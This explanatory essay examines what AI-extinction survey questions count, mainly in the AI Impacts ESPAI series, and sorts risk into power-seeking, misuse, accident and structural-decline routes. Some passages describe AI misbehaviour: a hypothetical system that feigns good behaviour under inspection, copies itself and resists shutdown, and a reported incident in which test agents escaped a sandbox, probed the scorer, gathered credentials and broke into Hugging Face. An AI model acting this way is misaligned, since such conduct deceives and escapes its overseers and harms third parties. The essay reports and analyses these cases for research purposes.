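# What AI extinction questions in expert surveys and forecasting tournaments count, and whether respondents had accidents in mind

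## What an AI extinction question counts, and the ways it could come true

For years researchers have tried to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. They survey people who publish on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They also run forecasting tournaments, in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate) give probabilities and debate them. Prediction markets let the public trade on similar questions. The median answer in the newest round of one survey series was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

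The 10% figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the research group AI Impacts. Its general question, which appears in Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), concerns advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other surveys have borrowed the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, adapted it for an audience at Harvard. The wording includes an outcome and a cause but not how one leads to the other. Respondents can answer 10% whether they have in mind machines seizing power, terrorists designing a virus with AI, or an automated warning system starting a nuclear war by mistake. Such a question is mechanism-agnostic, meaning that it counts an AI-caused outcome however it comes about.

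The words "causing" and "disempowerment" affect what the question counts. "Causing" can be read loosely or strictly. If a cult kills everyone with a disease that it designed with an AI's help, the AI is one cause among several, and a respondent who thinks the cult would have succeeded without the AI might not count it. Tournaments and markets try to settle such cases beforehand in resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened, but a survey can leave them to the respondent. "Disempowerment" means that humanity permanently loses the ability to shape its future while people survive, so an outcome can count even if nobody dies.

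### The routes

In the power-seeking pathway, an AI gains and keeps control over people or resources because that serves its goals. Suppose a company trains a system to run its business, but the system ends up with a slightly different aim from the one intended. It behaves well under inspection because bad behaviour would lead to retraining. Over some years it accumulates money, computing power and copies of itself on machines its owners can't reach, and when someone tries to switch it off, they can't. This could happen even if the aim is mundane. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that seeking power might in some cases be "instrumentally rational" for an AI, meaning useful as a step towards another goal.

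In the misuse pathway, people deliberately use AI to do mass harm. Hendrycks and colleagues recall Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. A similar group might release an engineered plague if it had an AI in place of the expert biologists Aum Shinrikyo lacked. In this case, the AI does what its users ask. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a group or individual who obtains control over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and uses it to dominate the world. The ESPAI wording leaves open whether that counts as disempowerment of "the human species" when a few humans still hold the power.

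The accident pathway covers catastrophes that no human intends and in which the AI does not seek power, such as the failure of a critical system. For example, two nuclear-armed states might hand early warning and retaliation to software, each because its officers would be too slow to respond to the other side's software. One program misreads a sensor and launches, the other retaliates within seconds, and the officers on both sides learn of it afterwards. Neither program would need to be very intelligent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, think it conceivable that AI systems could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

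An accident can also come from an AI that pursues a narrow task recklessly. A small case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The incident was not a catastrophe, and people disagree about how to interpret it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University said that the AI pursued its set goal in an unexpected way and showed no sign of scheming (Nolan, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The writer Cal Newport sees no "rogue" agent and blames OpenAI's sloppiness.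 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the behaviour as misaligned with the assigned tasks and the episode as a "warning shot".

There is a decent argument that accidents deserve only a small share of any extinction figure, because only a hostile agent might deliberately hunt down survivors. But some accidents would do their damage through things that spread or persist on their own, such as a disease or a nuclear winter. The argument is also much weaker when the question is about a less severe outcome, such as a million deaths.

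A slower structural decline has no single moment of disaster. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and ministries then do the same. Governments come to draw their revenue from automated industry and have little reason to listen to citizens. After some decades people are alive and perhaps comfortable, but they have no way to influence what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, traces the danger to interacting societal systems, "each individually moving away from human influence and control" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Critch and Krueger likewise list economic displacement and human enfeeblement separately from scenarios in which somebody deploys a dangerous system unwittingly or against their will.

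Strictly, this decline also meets the definition of an accident, since nobody intends it and no AI has to seek power. The reason to keep it separate is that it can happen even if every system works exactly as its owner wishes. Counting it as an accident gives accidents a larger share of the risk, even if beliefs about the risk stay the same, especially where the question counts disempowerment.

### Adding the routes together

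If each possible catastrophe falls under exactly one heading, the total probability is a plain sum:

P(outcome) = P(by power-seeking) + P(by misuse) + P(by accident) + P(by structural decline) + P(by any other route)

Each term on the right is the chance that the route starts, multiplied by the chance that it then leads to the outcome. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious AI-caused military accident this century, and that one such accident in 200 would end in extinction. These accidents add 0.2 × 0.005, or 0.1 percentage points, to her extinction estimate. She could therefore worry a great deal about accidents even though they barely raise her answer.

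The sum also means that one headline number can hide very different beliefs. Here are three invented respondents, none of whom sees any further route:

| | Power-seeking | Misuse | Accident | Structural decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Boris | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Clara | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 1.5% | 5% |

All three write "5%", but accidents make up a fiftieth of Anna's figure, half of Boris's and none of Clara's. These shares can't be worked out from the totals, but a survey could find them by asking for each pathway separately. Surveys often use medians (the middle answer), though, and the medians for the pathways may not add up to the median total. In the table, the pathway medians are 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.1% and 0.5%, which add up to 2.6%, although everyone's total is 5%. The four pathway means do add up to 5%, and the mean accident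 figure is about 0.87%.

Probabilities for overlapping categories can't simply be added to get a total. If a laboratory carelessly leaked a model and a terrorist used it to kill everyone, the catastrophe would count as both accident and misuse. A respondent who gives each category 3%, with 1% in the overlap, believes in a total of 5%, not 6%. Published categories often overlap much more than this. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of AI risk. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a much lower bar than extinction, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those 18 figures add up to more than 180%. This doesn't mean the experts made a mistake, because several catastrophes can happen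 in the same five years, and categories such as "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" can describe different parts of one event.

### What the wording counts and what people picture

Readers can tell from a question's wording whether it counts accidents, but not whether a respondent thought of them while answering. ESPAI's general question counts accidents.

Clara's zero shows why the difference matters. She may have considered accidents and decided that none could end humanity, in which case her 5% answers the question as written. Or she may never have thought of accidents, in which case her 5% leaves out something the question includes, and a reminder might raise it. A third possibility, probably a common one, is that she never built her answer from parts. She is fairly worried about AI, 5% seemed to fit that level of worry, and she would come up with the split in the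 table only when somebody asked for it.

A broad estimate can also be given a narrow label. "P(doom)" is the half-joking name for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, and Wikipedia keeps a list of such estimates by well-known people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* introduces the list as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but a footnote gives Wikipedia's much wider definition, which covers any "existentially catastrophic outcomes" that result from AI. Geoffrey Hinton's entry on the list is 50%. That figure includes the risk of a terrorist attack using an obedient AI under the wide definition, but not under the narrow one.

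### Labels that hold two pathways

"Loss of control" should mean that humans are unable to direct or stop AI systems. That covers both a machine that has outmanoeuvred its owners and two warning systems that escalate faster than any officer can react. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a statement in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", a phrase that specifies how bad and how lasting the result would be, but not how it would come about. Newspaper explanations also mix different mechanisms. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* starts from an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that the chance is more than 10% within a decade. Its few paragraphs on "loss of control" explain how this could happen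 by citing misinterpreted commands, bioweapons and AIs that tend to seek power.

"Rogue AI" has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for one of their four sources of catastrophic risk, which includes both power-seeking and proxy gaming, in which an AI pushes a flawed objective to an extreme. Proxy gaming can be merely reckless. They use "accidental" for a different category, organizational risks, meaning disasters like Chernobyl at the places that build or run AI. But that category also includes the theft of models by malicious actors, which can lead to misuse, and accidents in automated warfare fall under a third category, the AI race. The accident pathway as defined above is therefore spread across at least three of their four categories. They sort risks by where they arise, which is reasonable if the aim is to prevent them but makes it hard to tell how much of a forecast consists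 of accidents.

Some cases would be hard to classify under any scheme. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that drives humanity extinct because people are made of useful resources and depend on other useful resources. Nobody intends this, and the AI bears no ill will, so to the victims it would look like an industrial accident. But the AI takes the resources because they serve its goals, which makes it power-seeking. The Hugging Face break-in is also somewhat hard to classify. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that such mixed cases are to be expected, because training for success may instil both a drive to complete the task at hand and a drive to gain generally useful capabilities. A respondent who imagines the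 July events on a vastly larger scale could honestly call them either an accident or power-seeking.

### Evidence about what respondents had in mind

Researchers can investigate which mechanisms respondents imagined in several ways, all imperfect. One is to randomly assign respondents either an open question or a version that names a mechanism, so that any difference in the answers beyond random noise must come from the wording. Logically, the narrower version can't deserve a higher probability. If its answers are as high as the open question's, or higher, respondents may have had that mechanism in mind all along, or naming it may have made it vivid. The answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

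In scenario ratings, respondents rate how worrying or how likely particular scenarios are. These ratings can show that people take accidents seriously, but a rating of concern doesn't give a probability, and people can worry about a scenario without expecting it to end in extinction.

The written rationales that forecasters give for their probabilities are more direct evidence of what they were thinking. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* analyzes such rationales alongside a forecast about any sufficiently harmful "AI-driven event". But omissions from a rationale are hard to interpret. A forecaster who writes three paragraphs on takeover without mentioning accidents may have given them no weight, or may have found them too obvious to argue about.

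The most direct method is to ask respondents what would have caused the outcome if it happened. If they answer in percentages, these can be multiplied through, so a 50% accident share of a 5% total gives Boris's 2.5%. In many surveys, respondents instead pick one main cause, which loses more information than it seems to. If every respondent gave power-seeking 80% and accidents 20%, accidents would account for a fifth of the total probability but receive no votes. The options offered also matter. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave AI models the ESPAI question with the four categories of Hendrycks and colleagues as the possible causes. Because "rogue AI" was a single option, a vote for it could mean either a reckless optimiser or a power-seeking AI.

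## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. These researchers know how AI systems work, but AI Impacts doesn't select them for forecasting skill or knowledge of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

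### The four rounds

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts recruited only from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The 2016 round had 352 respondents. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either conference the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. For the 2023 round, it added four more venues and emailed about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 because people in a small pilot had responded much more often when offered that amount.

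AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to authors from the same six venues and got 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 in the title of its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it recruits from.

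### What each question counts

Respondents in every round have answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assume that HLMI will eventually exist and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The "extremely bad" option covers any route that runs through HLMI, whether a takeover, an engineered plague, an accident or a slow decline. It doesn't cover a nuclear war started by simple warning software before HLMI exists. Because extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome, a respondent might also count a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

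In 2022 AI Impacts added questions about extinction itself, to find out how bad these "extremely bad" outcomes were supposed to be. There are now three versions:

- In the general version, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. This counts power-seeking, misuse, accidents and structural decline. Even an accident with a fairly simple system counts, provided the system is a future advance and not software already in use.
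- The control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A power-seeking AI clearly counts. So do some accidents, such as two military programs that escalate before anyone can stop them. An accident in which officers could have overruled a false alarm but trusted it does not count, and neither does misuse in which the AI does exactly what a terrorist wants. Structural decline is a borderline case, since each owner may control his own systems while humanity as a whole can't steer the result.
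- The 100-year version, which AI Impacts first used in 2023, is the general version with "within the next 100 years" at the end. It counts the same pathways, but a decline that takes two centuries drops out.

No respondent answers more than one of these versions. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned about half of the respondents to the general version and about a quarter to each of the other two. Nearly all respondents also answered the "extremely bad" item.

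### The figures

Each cell gives the median, then the mean, then the number of answers where available.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact of HLMI | 5% | 5%; 14%; 559 | 5%; 9%; 2,704 | – |
| General version | not asked | 5%; 15.7%; 149 | 5%; 16.2%; 1,321 | 10%; 18.3% |
| Control version | not asked | 10%; 20.5%; 162 | 10%; 19.4%; 661 | – |
| 100-year version | not asked | not asked | 5%; 14.4%; 655 | – |
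| Three versions pooled | – | – | 5%; 16.6%; 2,637 | 10%; 18.2%; 1,489 |

The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the pooled mean for 2023 is a weighted average of the means for the three versions. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the same pooled result in round numbers (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

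The general version's median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but its mean rose by only about two points. Respondents tend to give round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of them gave 10% or more, depending on the version. In 2024 the pooled share was 51%. Because the sample is split almost evenly between answers of 5% or less and answers of 10% or more, a small shift in opinion can double the median. The means depend heavily on a pessimistic minority. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave at least 25%.

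In 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% for the general version, which covers disasters from any future AI, and 9% for the "extremely bad" item, which covers only disasters that run through HLMI. The gap is probably an effect of question format, because respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in the "extremely bad" item but give a single number in the general version. Taken literally, the gap would mean that researchers put at least 7 percentage points on catastrophes from systems short of HLMI, which could include accidents with military or industrial software. But the same subtraction for 2022 leaves less than 2 points.

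### The control version against the general version

In 2022 the control version drew a median of 10%, against 5% for the general version. One coherent person couldn't give both answers. If human inability to control advanced AI systems causes extinction, then future AI advances have caused it too, so every future that counts for the control version also counts for the general one. For any single person, then,

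P(general version) = P(control version) + P(AI causes it in some other way)

If the left side is 5% and the first term on the right is 10%, the last term would have to be −5%. Someone who held both beliefs would buy a $10 ticket that pays $100 if loss of control ends humanity, and sell a $5 ticket that pays $100 if AI ends humanity by any route. They would lose at least $5 whatever happened.

No respondent answered both versions. But if every researcher would give the control version a probability no higher than the general one, the median and mean for the whole profession would also be no higher for the control version. So either the group asked the control version included more worried people by chance, or the wording changed people's answers.

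Chance could easily have produced the 2022 medians, because the groups had only 149 and 162 people. Suppose that 48% of all researchers would have answered 10% or more to either version, the same share as for the "extremely bad" item that year, and that the rest would have answered 5% or less. Random assignment would then give a median of 5% in the general group and 10% in the control group about one time in five.

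In 2023 the groups were several times larger, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. Even this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control version's median only just reached 10%, with 51.4% of its respondents answering 10% or more.

The means are better evidence than the medians. The control version's mean was 4.8 points higher in 2022 and 3.2 points higher in 2023. Going by the standard deviations in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2022 gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it could be noise. The 2023 gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one survey in a hundred. So there is probably an effect of about three points, which the doubling of the median exaggerates. The mean would rise by that much if only one respondent in twenty answered 80% instead of 16%.

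The 100-year version is also narrower than the general version, and its mean was 1.8 points lower, as logic requires, though that gap could be chance. This makes it stranger that restricting the cause raised people's answers, since restricting the time seems to have lowered them a little.

### Why a narrower question might get a higher answer

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an account in 1994 that would explain this. According to their support theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. The probability that a person gives to a hypothesis A, when the alternative is B, is

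P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. If "future AI advances causing extinction" has a support of 1 and its alternative a support of 19, the answer is 5%. The words "inability to control" might call up a machine that resists being switched off, a case that the vaguer wording had left in the back of the respondent's mind. If this raises the support to 2, the answer becomes 2/21, or nearly 10%.

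The theory's central claim is that breaking a hypothesis into its parts tends to increase its support, s. If A consists of two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Usually the parts add up to more than the whole. In ESPAI a single part got more than the whole, which the inequality permits but doesn't require. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a similar case in 1983. People rated a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than a thousand people as more likely than a flood anywhere in North America that drowns as many. The earthquake gave the flood a cause, which made it easier to imagine.

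Support theory might also explain the low mean for the "extremely bad" item, since the question lists four other outcomes and so leads respondents to give those outcomes more probability. It doesn't explain why the mean fell from 14% to 9% in a year.

The higher control figure could also simply reflect how respondents read the questions. Some may have estimated the chance of extinction assuming that control had already failed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that humans will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 10% chance that this would end in extinction if it happened. Her answer to the control question should be 3%, but if she misreads it this way she will answer 10%, and she could still coherently answer 5% to the general question. Others may take "causing" strictly and blame careless people for the disaster instead of AI advances, in which case the control question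 no longer covers a subset of the general one.

Wording has much larger effects elsewhere in the survey than the three-point difference between the two questions about extinction. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. Yet a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than humans would seem able to do every job. In 2024 the two dates were still 56 years apart, according to Portfolio.

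The published 2024 figures don't show whether the gap persisted. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three versions pooled. If AI Impacts again gave the general version to half of the respondents, the other half averaged about 18.1%. That average is consistent with means of 21% for the control version and 15% for the 100-year version, much as in 2023, but also with 18% for both. The medians may now coincide at 10%.

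### What the comparison can say about accidents

In principle, the comparison could have been informative. The three invented respondents from the earlier table all give 5% to the general version. Anna thinks almost entirely of power-seeking, so she would give nearly 5% to the control version too. Clara thinks mostly of misuse and structural decline, so she would give about 0.5%. Boris would give between 1% and 3.5%, depending on how many of the accidents he has in mind are unstoppable. If researchers were mostly like Clara, the control version should have drawn far lower answers than the general one.

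Answers didn't drop when the question was narrowed, which is some evidence that many researchers think of AI extinction as roughly the same thing as losing control of AI. The evidence isn't strong, because the vivid wording could have raised answers by as much as the narrower scope should have lowered them. Answers also wouldn't drop if people picked one number to express their general level of worry. Even respondents who had loss of control in mind may have meant either power-seeking or an accident.

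Support theory, by contrast, suggests that many answers to the general version may leave out accidents, even though its wording includes them. If naming a pathway raises the answer because people otherwise forget it, then the headline figure partly omits pathways that the question doesn't name. Loss of control is among the most widely discussed AI dangers, so researchers who need a reminder of it would probably also need one about faulty warning systems, which none of the three versions mentions. A version that named an accident could test this, preferably alongside one that named misuse, to see whether naming any cause has the same effect.

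### The dispute over who responds

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 round. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that questions framed in this way promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. The article also discusses effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Critics say this focus distracts from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

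A refusal like Dietterich's affects the statistics only if many sceptics do the same. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues that few do. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Extinction first comes up on the survey's third page, and only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

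This supports the 5% figure well, but a similar calculation gives less support to the control version's 10%. If the missing 5% of researchers all held views below 10%, the share at 10% or more would fall from 51.4% to about 49%, and the median would fall below 10%.

The 85% who never responded are a bigger worry. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could say why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. From this Grace guesses that something like 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks even that is unlikely. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. If a tenth of the non-respondents would have answered 0% and the rest resembled the respondents, that share would fall to 53% and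 the median would stay at 5%. If one in six would have answered 0%, the share would fall just below half and the median would drop below 5%, although the mean would fall only from 9% to about 8%. The 5% median is therefore fairly robust, though a large boycott by sceptics could have changed it.

Worried researchers might also be unusually keen to respond, and Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably are. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and safety researchers are very unlikely to make up a larger share than that. Among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports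 a mean of 50.5% among a self-selected audience who answered a slightly altered general version of the question before the event. The two groups differ in other ways, but a median of 5% would be surprising if ESPAI's respondents were mainly worried researchers.

Some groups responded less often than others, which biases the results in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher extinction figures. More experienced researchers seem to be less concerned. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 48% of researchers with at least 20 years in their field gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of 5% or more, so the median in that group was below 5%.

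None of this answers Dietterich's complaint about the framing. Grace's most relevant reply is that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. She also concedes that answers depend on the wording, which is why AI Impacts uses several wordings, but all of them mention extinction. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The results are compatible, since somebody can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. They suggest that most researchers aren't thinking about extinction until a questionnaire mentions it.

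### Does "5%" mean 5%?

Respondents who consider extinction a remote possibility may also write a figure like 5% because it looks small, without meaning one chance in twenty. The main evidence comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who in 2023 asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other graduates'.

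Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%. If everyone who answered 5% meant a tiny number, the true distribution would have an odd gap, with many people above 10% and hardly anyone near 5%. She adds that if examples of rare events reliably lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about AI would give lower figures, because they would already have met such examples. In ESPAI, their figures are similar or somewhat higher.

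These are good arguments against reading 5% as one in a million, but weaker ones against reading it as a polite way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", which might mean anything from 1% to 10%. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and we can learn little about the smaller components of a risk from such a rough total. In the earlier example, military accidents added a tenth of a percentage point to a respondent's total, which is too little to change her answer if she rounds to the nearest five.

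### What respondents pictured

Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, which is reassuring about bias. But they described their previous thinking with phrases like "It has come up in conversation a few times", and it seems unlikely that they estimated takeover, misuse and accidents separately and then added them up. The number alone therefore doesn't show that a respondent has considered these pathways.

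Grace lists uncertainty about what respondents imagine among the survey's main weaknesses, though she is mostly concerned with outcomes. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and she suspects that literal extinction is a small part of what they fear. She also points out that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does. This could matter a good deal for accidents. A respondent who pictures everybody dead may think of a virus or a nuclear exchange, either of which could start by mistake, while one who pictures humanity out of power is more likely to think of a takeover or a slow decline. Both respondents answer the same question, because the versions join the two outcomes with an "or".

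AI Impacts has collected material that could show whether people answering the general extinction question were thinking of a rogue machine, a terrorist or a faulty sensor. While testing the survey, it had people take it and talk aloud about what they thought the questions meant and how they answered them. But neither the methods FAQ nor AI Impacts' results page for 2023 describes what the testers said about the extinction questions. The results page mentions interviews with computer science graduate students and others only as a way of refining new questions.

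Written comments are the other possible source. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire includes an optional item where respondents can say which considerations were important in their preceding answers, and a random subset of respondents gets open questions of this kind. Grace read some of these comments and observed that "a number of respondents" mention outcomes similar to extinction, but she gives no count of the causes they mention.

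## How researchers rate particular scenarios

AI Impacts also asks researchers about specific dangers, including one that resembles an accident and one that resembles a takeover. It asks how much concern a danger deserves or how important a problem is, not how likely it is to lead to extinction.

### Eleven scenarios for the next thirty years

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 1,345 respondents judged whether each of eleven scenarios deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Three of the scenarios, as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, bear most directly on extinction:

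- "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", for example by developing and using powerful weapons.
- AI systems whose goals are wrong "become very powerful" and leave humans a smaller part in decisions.
- "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)".

The table sorts all eleven scenarios by pathway. Each percentage is the share of respondents who chose substantial or extreme concern, and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

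| Scenario | Pathway | Could it describe an accident? | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information spreads easily | Misuse | Only if nobody means to deceive | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion | Misuse or power-seeking | Yes, if the system is just chasing clicks | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups make powerful tools | Misuse | Only if a weapon gets out by mistake | 73% | 69–72% |
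| Authoritarian rulers control their people | Misuse | No | 73% | 69–72% |
| Economic inequality worsens | Structural decline | No | 71% | 69–72% |
| Biased AI makes injustice worse | Structural decline | Yes, though hardly a deadly one | – | – |
| Wrongly set goals cause a catastrophe | Accident or power-seeking | Yes | – | 43% or 46% |
| People spend less time with each other | Structural decline | No | – | – |
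| Automation leaves most people powerless | Structural decline | No | – | – |
| AI with the wrong goals becomes very powerful | Power-seeking | Hardly | – | 43% or 46% |
| Automation makes it hard to find meaning | Structural decline | No | – | – |

The catastrophe from wrongly set goals comes closest to an accident. "Not set right" suggests that the designers made a mistake and nobody wanted the result. But the wording doesn't specify why the system acted, so respondents can give the same answer with different cases in mind. A system ordered to end a war quickly might build a terrible weapon because that was the fastest way to do it. Another might build the same weapon to stop people from switching it off, which would be power-seeking.

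In the scenario about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the AI ends up with power that humans used to have. Even here, the word "become" is a little vague about how this happens. Ministries and firms might hand over decisions one at a time because the systems perform well, which would be closer to structural decline than to a seizure of power.

None of the eleven scenarios describes the failure of a critical system, such as a false alarm in nuclear early warning. Respondents could add a scenario under "other", but only 115 did, and 75% of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. So the survey offers almost no information about how seriously researchers take accidents in which a fairly simple program fails at a critical moment.

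### From 2023 to 2024

Misinformation came first in both years, well ahead of misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended). In 2024, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about misinformation, compared with 46% and 43% for the two misaligned-AI scenarios. Portfolio's wording doesn't make clear which of the two got 46%, but they differ by only three points.

In 2023, wrongly set goals and powerful misaligned AI each probably drew substantial or extreme concern from between a third and a half of participants. AI Impacts reported that every scenario drew this level of concern from at least a third of participants, and that six drew it from more than half. Five of those six are the scenarios with 2023 figures in the table. The sixth was probably biased AI, which came next in a chart that AI Impacts ordered from most to least extreme concern. Wrongly set goals came seventh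 in that chart and powerful misaligned AI tenth. The 2024 figures for both fall in the same range, so concern about them could have risen by about ten points or not at all.

The median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question doubled between these two rounds, from 5% to 10%, but researchers didn't become much more worried about the five scenarios with figures for both years. Concern about each changed by no more than about four points, and concern about false information and manipulation fell slightly.

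### Russell's argument about what the objective leaves out

In another ESPAI item, respondents read a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, and then judged the problem it describes. According to the full text on AI Impacts' results page, Russell is worried about machines that are very good at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". A good decision here is one that scores highly on the machine's utility function (the measure it tries to maximise). He argues that this function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because this helps it to succeed in its task.

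Russell adds that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of these. He compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water a day. It sends h units down a canal to a power station and leaves r units in the river, where towns downstream draw their drinking water. Each unit in the canal produces two units of electricity, and the engineers have told the program to maximise electricity:

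maximise U = 2h, where h + r = 100 and neither h nor r can be negative

The objective depends on only one of the two variables, so n = 2 and k = 1. If a plan leaves any water in the river, moving one more unit into the canal raises U by 2, so that plan can't be the best one. The program therefore sets h = 100 and r = 0, which leaves the towns with nothing to drink.

The towns' water doesn't appear in U, and every unit left in the river could have produced more electricity, so the program goes to the extreme. A weaker program that stopped at h = 80 would have produced 160 of the possible 200 units of electricity and left the towns 20 units of water. Producing the last 40 units of electricity leaves the towns with no water, so a better optimiser does more harm here than a mediocre one. Russell's "often" matters because the omitted variable has to compete with the objective for something. The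 colour of the control room doesn't affect how much electricity the program can produce, so optimising U wouldn't push it to any extreme.

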